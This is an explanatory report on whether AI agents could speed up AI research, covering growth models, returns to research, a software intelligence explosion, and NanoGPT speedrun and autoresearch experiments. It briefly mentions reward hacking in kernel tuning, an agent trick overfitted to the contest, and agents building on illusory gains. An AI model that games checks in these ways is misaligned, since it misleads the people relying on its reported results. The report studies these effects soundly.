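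Taking over more tasks helps far more than getting better at the same ones:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

These limits assume infinitely productive machines. However intelligent AI is, it cannot produce a tenfold speedup until it takes over about half of the tasks humans do. If it took over 80 percent of them, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough.

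The results depend heavily on θ. In 2019 Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median was about −1. Their data came from differences between people on research teams, so applying the figure to AI is an extrapolation. Jones adds that his computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has advanced far more slowly.

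He expects the largest speedups in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. These figures measure immediate effects. If each advance makes the next one harder, the long-run speedup is smaller.

### Transfer to larger scale, and problems that open others

Developers usually try out a change on a small language model because experiments on large ones are expensive. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how often the findings fail to transfer. One reason is that small models are unusually hard to tune. Their results depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, so a new idea may look good only because its settings happened to suit it. The paper proposes a way to divide the computing budget so that small experiments predict the results of large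 ones better. The method is meant for changes to the model, and improving the training data probably needs a different method. If the proposed method works, AI agents could do much more of their searching with small experiments.

Some ideas developed on small models also work well on large ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give the example of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

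An idea can also make further ideas possible. In November 2024, a contributor to the speedrun cut training time by 8 percent by adapting a pattern of connections from computer vision, and contributors built on that pattern in later records. Another record came from lowering a constant from 30 to 15, which gives others little to build on.

Adding new ingredients to combine can have a much larger effect. Ten ingredients that a recipe may include or leave out make 1,024 possible recipes, and 20 make more than a million. The economist Martin Weitzman concluded in 1998 that new ideas would eventually multiply faster than people could test them. Continual gains then depend on picking out the promising combinations, so it again matters whether the landscape has a pattern to learn.

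The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said that the AI tools of early 2026 either solved a problem or failed, and were "really bad at creating partial progress" that others could use. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, so his remark may not hold for current models.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty treat the possible improvements to a program as apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them. An agent picks faster for the same money but can't reach above a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

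share of apples left = λ × e^(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−rH·xH)

where xH and xA are the amounts spent on people and agents, and rH and rA are the rates at which they find the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. Only people reduce the second.

For example, suppose an agent can reach 60 percent of the apples and finds them at a rate of 0.5 per $1,000, five times the human rate of 0.1.

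| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 38% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 55% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 60% | 86% |

Working alone, the agent picks more apples than people do for the same money until spending reaches about $9,000. But the best plan is to switch to people at about $3,600, when the agent has picked half of all the apples and the next dollar would pick as many if spent on a person. With a budget of $10,000, this plan picks 74 percent of the apples, more than either could alone. A second copy of the agent would add almost nothing, since it can reach only the same branches.

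A stronger model reaches higher. If the next one can reach 80 percent, progress jumps again and then stalls again until another model arrives.

Unlike the apple-picking model, most models of AI research assume either that AI multiplies what human researchers achieve or that it replaces them, so that more computing power adds more researchers. If AI multiplies researchers, the curve of progress against spending gets steeper when a better AI model arrives and stays steeper. If AI replaces them, spending on agents keeps bringing the kind of returns that spending on people used to bring, at a falling price. In the apple-picking model, progress rises steeply with spending on any one agent and then plateaus. When people take over again, they start from a better position but remove the same percentage of the remaining inefficiency per dollar as before.

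Progress across a whole company could look smooth in all three cases because, as Cunningham and Shetty point out, new models appear often, developers keep improving harnesses, and human discoveries give agents new things to find. To distinguish the three cases, researchers would have to keep one model and its harness fixed while raising its budget.

Most of the evidence that Cunningham and Shetty cite is about how deep the improvements are. In about two days of autoresearch, an agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, many of them adjustments to constants. Together, these cut the time to match GPT-2 by around 11 percent. Two AI contributions to the speedrun saved roughly 1 percent each, compared with 21 percent for Muon. The most direct evidence for the predicted curves comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents led at small budgets and people overtook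 them at larger ones. But RE-Bench dates from 2024, and the other examples are mostly individual successes and remarks by experts. Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of how far agents could reach in March 2026 also varies, from about a week of professional work in one place to about a month in another.

Later tests support the idea that newer models reach higher scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models between ten and a thousand times the usual token budgets on seven benchmarks. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. On some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores kept rising well past the usual budgets, so an apparent plateau may only mean that the test ended too soon. However, the results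 do not test the central claim about depletion, because these benchmarks consist of separate tasks and solving one does not use up the easy gains on the next.

The agents can also grow taller. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating any test that agents have failed whenever a new model comes out. Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which agents work on AI itself, and the apples they pick make the next generation taller. This growth sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach. If one extra centimeter of height brings in enough apples to make the next generation more than one centimeter taller, growth continues without human help. If the apples just out of reach are too sparse, growth can stop even when there are plenty higher up.

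The model leaves out several of the features above. It assumes that finding one apple never helps find another and that computing power for experiments is never scarce. It also omits the help AI gives people, which could speed up human progress even after agents working alone have stalled.

### Narrow ability could accelerate alone

The feedback loop in AI research needs only the abilities that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow, as opposed to the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. They think the narrow abilities could plausibly include algorithm design, programming and much of mathematics, where checking is comparatively easy. Better algorithms could make AI better at finding more algorithms, even if it improves slowly at work that is harder to check, for example because that work needs data nobody has collected.

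Suppose the total elasticity of algorithmic progress is 1.2. This is above the threshold of one, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens the effect of efficiency on broad ability by 0.4 percent. The relevant sum for broad ability is then 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below one, so growth in broad ability slows even as algorithmic efficiency accelerates.

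Narrow gains might not stay separate from broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which might quickly improve broad abilities too. Alternatively, agents might keep raising benchmark scores without making the major breakthroughs that further progress needs.

### Rating seven kinds of research

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at harness design, because testing ideas there takes few resources, and worse at pretraining, where feedback is slow. But a harness may only bring out what the model can already do. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, found that harnesses mainly made existing abilities more reliable and that real innovation was rare.

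It is harder to judge whether gains from better training data can continue. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text brings a one-time gain, but that AI systems could keep designing new tasks for models to practice on.

In the table, M marks ratings based at least partly on a measurement. The other ratings are based on argument. For training recipes and architectures, the measurement is the estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale.

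| Kind of research | Room to improve | Checking a result | Cost per test | Pattern to learn | Dependence on other parts | Transfer to large scale | Opens new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuning | Limited for each kernel (M) | Cheap but open to reward hacking (M) | Low | Strong | High | Good | Few |
| Training recipes | Large | Easy for small models | Low to high | Some | High | Uneven (M) | Some |
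| Training data | Unknown | Slow | High | Unknown | High | Uncertain | Many |
| New architectures | Large | Slow | High | Some | High | Uneven (M) | Many |
| Harness design | Limited by the model (M) | Cheap on benchmarks | Low | Some | High | Uncertain | Few |
| Mathematics | No general ceiling | Cheap for formal proofs | Low | Strong | Low | Not relevant | Many |
| Laboratory science | Varies | Slow | High | Varies | High | Uncertain | Many |

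## What past research records show about diminishing returns

Most of these ratings rest on argument, but a few fields have decades of records of how much research people did and how much the technology improved. The best-known collection is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Charles Jones (of the growth equation) and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. If a technology improves by 10 percent a year with 100 researchers, and later by 10 percent a year with 200, research productivity has halved.

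"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" examined the whole US economy, individual firms, and fields including computer chips, crop yields and medicine, and found that research productivity was falling everywhere. The number of transistors that fit in a given area of a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers. If progress is proportional to staff, a team of the original size working on the later chips would have raised density by about 2 percent a year instead of 40.

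Returns to research can still be high when ideas are getting harder to find. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and density doubled about 20 times in the same four decades or so, or about five times for each doubling of effort. By the measure used in the growth models, the returns to research were therefore near 5, far above the threshold of 1.

Estimated returns to research are much lower for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues measured its technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. They measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1948 to 2014, effort grew by 5.15 percent a year and productivity by only 1.41 percent. Their central estimate of the returns is 0.32. If AI research had returns that low and AI did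 all of it on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last.

It is harder to establish how much the number of researchers mattered. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed the same US data. The number of researchers and productivity had risen together so smoothly (their correlation was 0.974) that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating the two exponents in Jones's equation. The reanalysis could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on progress. That would be strange, but rejecting it requires grounds other than these data.

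Choosing what to count as research is another problem. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they couldn't work out how to count all the research behind it, including work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They reported the cases they felt most confident about.

### Histories of software

Software is closer to AI research, and the best record comes from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Its developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. They also know how much faster hardware raises the program's rating, so Erdil and colleagues could convert rating points into efficiency, with about 99 points equivalent to a doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests that the project's shared testing platform completed each day.

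They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. They estimated the returns to research at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value above 1. Their separate estimate for duplicated effort implies that the project needed nearly six times as many tests to progress twice as fast.

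A cruder method divides Stockfish's efficiency growth, 55 percent a year, by its testing growth, 23 percent a year, and gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the fitted estimate. This method is reliable mainly when efficiency and testing have both settled into steady growth. It would give infinite returns for a project that made any progress with a constant staff. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of ratio to put the returns to AI research at about 1, so that number could be well off.

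For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started with a range of possible returns from about 0.03 to 37, then narrowed it using that rate and the number of people publishing in the field.

| Kind of software | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of returns | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
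| Reinforcement learning (Atari games) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the data behind it are especially thin. The two-year doubling comes from the usual two-year doubling for hardware and a remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

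*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of this work for general readers, gives more weight to chess because its data are the best. It considers returns above 1 very plausible for software, but does not treat the data as strong evidence that software alone could produce runaway growth. Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. A fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only if each one takes less computing power to run, but the vision data measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs.

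### The case that feedback could win

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses these estimates to examine what would happen if AI could do every AI research task while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

Its simplest model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and lasts a month and a half, the third lasts a little over a month, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If the number of papers needed triples each time instead, the second doubling takes six papers and lasts three months, and each later doubling lasts longer than the one before. If the number doubles each time, every doubling lasts two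 months, which corresponds to returns of 1.

Eth and Davidson estimate the actual returns by starting with the 1.4 for computer vision. They argue that this figure leaves out improvements made after the main training phase and ways of making models think faster, which might double it. It also leaves out new abilities, since it covers only achieving existing ones with less computing, and including them might double it again. These adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because these AI researchers would not have the growing supply of chips that past researchers had.

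At a value of 2, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 30 percent less time than the last, while at 0.5 it would take twice as long. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is "at least decently likely" under these conditions, but are not confident. Each of their adjustments could change the estimate by more than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold, so the conclusion depends more on their judgment than on the historical data.

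Progress could still be fast with returns below 1. If software efficiency was doubling every month when AI took over the research, returns of 0.7 would make each doubling take about 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in just under a year. Returns must eventually fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, partly because people keep gaining from specialization and culture.

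### Can AI labor replace experiments?

The adjustment for fixed hardware is the hardest to get right. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers came from better hardware. Even the chess record doesn't separate researchers' contribution from that of hardware, because it measures effort by the number of tests.

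AI researchers might get around a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping each run as soon as the answer is clear. They could also learn more from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought gives a similar answer to the objection that training a successor takes months. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could complete the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

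But some past gains may have come from algorithms that nobody could run until companies bought more chips. Each time the hardware grew, researchers found the easy improvements first. With a fixed stock of chips, they would eventually run out of them.

Whitfill and Wu inferred how far labor can replace computing power, measured by the elasticity of substitution, from what AI companies bought. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, and a company responds by using 2 percent more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, plentiful AI labor can largely make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, in which case a fixed human staff could also produce explosive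 growth. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The first version of the model simply compares computing power with staff. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and the companies shifted heavily toward it. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which suggests that computing power and staff are good substitutes.

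The second version counts experiments instead. A test at close to full size needs more computing power as the leading models grow, so its price rose faster than wages even though chips got cheaper. The companies still kept spending a larger share on experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

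There are reasons to doubt both results. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. For the second version, Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. They also estimated some wages from job postings and salary websites. With only four companies and so many guesses, they could not say which version to believe.

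### How fast language models' algorithms improve

The second input to the calculation is how fast the technology improves. For language models, most estimates range from about threefold to tenfold a year. They differ partly because they measure different things.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given pretraining result halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. They compared hundreds of published models, and the 95 percent interval is wide, with halving times of 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Another researcher has argued that the method overstates progress because newer, more efficient models also tend to be larger. Correcting for this might make the total gain since 2012 ten times smaller and lower the yearly gain to about twofold.

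The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen faster, by about tenfold a year since late 2021, because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better software. Eth and Davidson settle on a rate between the two, doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. Ho's later tenfold estimate also counts gains made after pretraining. By one estimate, the step to reasoning models alone improved performance about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, though these models also cost much more to run.

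### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even for pretraining alone, a single yearly rate may be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Then they measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same result.

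Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain each. Combining them gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100-fold, so something else had to explain most of the 22,000-fold gain.

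Some researchers concluded that a few inventions become more valuable as computing budgets grow. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage widened with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The trend implies a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer at 2023 budgets. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by learning to divide their budgets better between larger models and more data, which also matters more at large scale.

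Together with the smaller improvements, this comes to a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that gain, counted in doublings. At the smallest scale considered, the same inventions might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than chips improved over a decade.

The large figure is an extrapolation, since the biggest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the leading models of 2023 were thousands of times larger. Researchers have also spent far less time learning how to scale up LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two changes would still explain most of the reconstructed gain even if the measured difference in how the networks scale were off by a quarter in either direction.

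Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue after invention stops. Suppose a company found its last new idea years ago and trains the same kind of transformer with a budget that grows about fourfold a year. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's lead widens as the budget grows, but they show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

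If training compute stopped growing, that 63 percent would fall to zero at once. Any further gains would have to come from new ideas, which might become harder to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention may look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments and be valuable only at a scale too large to test. The company would still have some advantage over the researchers of 2012, because if it found an invention as important as the transformer, it would get the full large-scale benefit immediately.

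The smaller gain at small scale weakens the case for self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. The 20-fold gain at small scale contains only about 37 percent as many doublings as the 3,360-fold gain at large scale. If the same researchers produced both, dividing progress by effort would put returns at small scale at little more than a third of those at large scale. A company with today's budgets might do better, but estimates based on years of rapidly growing budgets are probably too high if budgets stop growing.

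### From human researchers to AI

All these records describe human researchers, and the number of researchers in a field usually grows slowly. Research effort on chips, for example, grew by about 7 percent a year. AI labor could increase far more suddenly, because the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. At the rate of duplication estimated for Stockfish, a hundredfold increase in effort would make progress about six times as fast. But effort never grew nearly that much within a few months in any of these fields, so the sixfold figure is a guess.

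AI systems that do research also differ from human researchers in ways that could raise or lower the returns. A growing field may have to hire less able people, in which case some of the measured decline in productivity reflects the new staff rather than harder problems. Copies of a model don't get worse as a company runs more of them, but they all have the same training and may keep proposing the same ideas, whereas a hundred people would have different ones. A successor model may also be able to do research that its predecessor could not do however much a company spent on running it, and adding up the hours of human researchers doesn't measure that kind of change.

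## Experiments on one fixed target: the NanoGPT speedrun

Comparing human and AI researchers directly requires a problem that both have worked on and a record of the resources each used. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public competition that produced the Muon optimizer, comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips, competing to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text in the least training time. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. At 3.28, the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 3.8 percent.

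The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the competition's code repository, let contestants change the network, the optimizer, the code that runs on the chips and almost anything else except the data. The loss varies a little from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target. They also publish the code for every record.

### Two years of records

In April 2026 a researcher at METR classified all 77 records since May 2024, with help from Claude Code. The 36 contributors had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most of it came from fairly obvious changes, such as one contributor's switch to a newly released software library, which saved 30 percent. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a 21-fold speedup, which leaves about 1.5-fold for the deep ideas and breakthroughs, including Muon.

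Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas added a further factor of 3, and ideas invented for the speedrun added a further factor of 1.6. The imports mostly came first, so the early progress was largely catching up with what other researchers already knew. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records rest on such an invention.

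Progress has also stalled and restarted. The record stood at about 2.9 minutes in January 2025 and had barely moved by August. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the changes that ended the stall, and by March 2026 contributors had halved the time. Plotting the record against the effort people put in would have been a better guide to further progress than plotting it against the calendar, where the record might have looked close to its minimum in August 2025.

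AI systems were not much help at first. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. Later that year, in *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath used OpenAI's o3 model to generate about 900 variants of the record program. The best cut the time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, or 1.4 percent, mainly by storing some large matrices at lower precision.

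Four official records from late 2025 and early 2026 are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four records as deep, but added that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. In June 2026 the AI company Recursive announced a larger gain in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. The company's automated system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, almost 3 percent.

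A list of records leaves out the failures. For the four records credited to agents, nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people guided them.

### What people and agents get for their money

The expenditure horizon, which METR proposed in July 2026, is the budget above which people improve a given target more cheaply than an AI agent does. Finding it requires cost curves for both people and the agent, because the horizon is where the two curves cross.

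For the human curve, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. The total was about 142 hours for 9.8 percent of improvement, or 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR then used a language model to estimate the hours behind the other records from their code and discussions. The model's estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR raised all its estimates by 58 percent. The adjusted estimates come to about 16 hours per 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The whole two-year effort took about 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

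In the first 18 records, which were mostly imports, a 1 percent gain cost only around $200. Since then, contributors have cut the time by another 57 percent, and the cost of each further 1 percent has not visibly risen. In Jones's growth equation, a steady cost corresponds to a β near zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

The estimates of human time are also rough. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours, while the language model's estimate was about 7. METR also left out roughly 500 additional hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records.

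For the agents' curves, METR started six models from record 78, which took 85.6 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including experiments on as many as 32 H100s. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy scores will seem to improve through luck alone, so METR reran every program that claimed progress at least 40 times. In those reruns, the programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than record 78.

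Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. For these models and GPT-5.2, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same extra speedup. People kept paying the same $2,500 for each further gain, so the human line eventually overtakes the agents' curves, crossing GPT-5.5's at $2,300 and Opus 4.8's at $3,300. The shortest horizon among the four models that made any progress is $600, and the other two models have a horizon of zero. The test did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

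The horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR has underestimated the human effort, as the 500 missing hours suggest, the agents are worth more than the middle row implies. The speedups don't depend on the estimate of human effort, and they are small, equal to one or two typical human contributions.

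The speedrun's maintainer would accept changes that account for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick, which freezes part of the network once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target, is too closely fitted to this contest. The maintainer's favorite change was a faster data loader, which GPT-5.5 came up with after timing the steps of its own training runs. But the agents' work was "mostly fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants that largely rearranged a few settings.

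These curves have roughly the shape the apple-picking model predicts, with quick early gains that fade as spending rises. But METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The starting program also contained changes earlier agents had found, which probably removed some of the easy gains. And the measure will stop working if agents improve enough, because an agent whose returns faded no faster than people's would never fall behind, and its horizon would be undefined.

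### Eighteen models over several days

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, has tested newer models for longer. It uses a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer, its settings and the starting weights of the model being trained.

In the first attempt, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect gave agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 access to the internet. After about 10,000 training runs, Opus reached 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Both agents depended on ideas that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

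*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (Prime Intellect, August 2026) reports 153 runs of 18 models, each on eight H200 chips without internet access. The agents began with a training program that needs 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, and the best human claim was 2,600. To set a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from random seeds it could not choose, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

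The table gives the best run for some of the models, calculated from the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column is the share of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps that the agent closed.

| Model | Days | Steps saved on first day | Steps saved per later day | Final steps | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 | 2,726 | 82% |
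| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 130 | 23 | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.0 | 170 | 15 | 3,105 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 56 | – | 3,234 | 8% |

All the longer runs slowed down, but most had not stopped improving. Fable 5 saved about as many steps in its last week or so as on its first day. It's hard to say where the others would have leveled off, since most ran for only two or three days.

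The size of Fable 5's lead is uncertain for the same reason. After one day it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, and two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps at that point. Fable 5 then ran three times as long. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so these runs are better than typical. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for noise to explain.

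Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17 percent, and Opus 4.8 cut it by 8 percent. Opus 4.8 managed only 1.5 percent in METR's test, so part of the gap between that figure and Fable 5's comes from differences between the tests. A likely reason is that Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the best human result, where many known improvements were still available, whereas METR's started at the best result of the time. The two tests also measure different things. Prime Intellect's counts only steps, so a change that makes each step slower is not penalized.

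No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that most models had similar ideas and that the better models ran better experiments. The better models repeated tests with borderline results before giving up on an idea, removed parts that no longer helped, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful idea because of its own bugs.

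Agents also often make the opposite mistake and build on results that aren't real improvements. In eight other speedrun runs, *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that only 16 percent of the results that agents took for improvements had really beaten the best so far, yet the agents based later experiments on 91 percent of them. The harness seems to matter less than the model. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared several harnesses on the same task and found that the differences in the final records were small compared with the noise.

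### Tuning and new methods in autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch has a similar target, the time needed to train a model that beats GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, again with eight H100s. In March 2026, an agent working on a small 12-layer model found about 20 changes that improved it. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, and VentureBeat reported that they cut its training time by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Karpathy documents these records in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which credits the agent with every improvement in the faster version.

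Most of the improvements were probably tuning. Karpathy published a chart of a shorter session in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List) lists the changes, almost all of which are to settings, such as a smaller batch of training text per step and different learning rates.

A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy described the results as "a bunch of tuning" plus changes to the network, including the smear gate and the backout connection. The agent had to write new code for these, but it didn't invent them. Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors were already using both in 2025.

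The record before the agent's first one cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, more than twice the agent's gain, mainly because Karpathy switched to a better training dataset that a user had recommended. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent cannot change the data, so it could not have found this improvement.

Agents might come up with a wider range of ideas if they are given a broader goal. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gave agents several targets, including models with fewer parameters and training that uses less memory. The agents made 32 distinct findings, 20 of which counted as improvements during the search. One finding was to pass text through the same layers several times, which human researchers are also studying.

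Any given program has a best value for each setting, but a change elsewhere in the program can move that value. In Prime Intellect's test, Opus 5 set a new record by revisiting a setting after the rest of the recipe had changed. Tuning can therefore continue for as long as someone supplies new parts to tune. In all these experiments the agent itself stayed the same, unlike in experiments where agents rewrite their own code.

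A second agent that can change only the settings would show how much of a gain comes from tuning. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) included such an agent. On English text, changes to the network's design accounted for 81 percent of the improvement and tuning for the other 19 percent. On molecules written as strings of letters, the agent restricted to tuning did better than the one that could change everything, so a split measured on one problem is weak evidence about the split on another.

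### Controls for a fixed target

With a fixed target, researchers can draw an agent's cost curve and compare it with the human one. If the agent's curve flattens, they need to know whether the agent has run out of ideas or no further improvement is possible. The best control is to check whether people are still making progress from the same point. In METR's test they were, and by July 2026 human and other contributors had pushed the record below anything METR's agents achieved, so the agents had not reached the lowest possible result.

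Noise in the timings becomes a problem before the floor on run time does. One percent of an 85-second run is 0.85 seconds, and when one contributor reran the existing record on other hardware, the time changed by 0.64 seconds. Contestants therefore rerun the old record on their own machine and report only the difference. Results from autoresearch have a similar limitation, because each run finds the best model for a particular machine and time limit.

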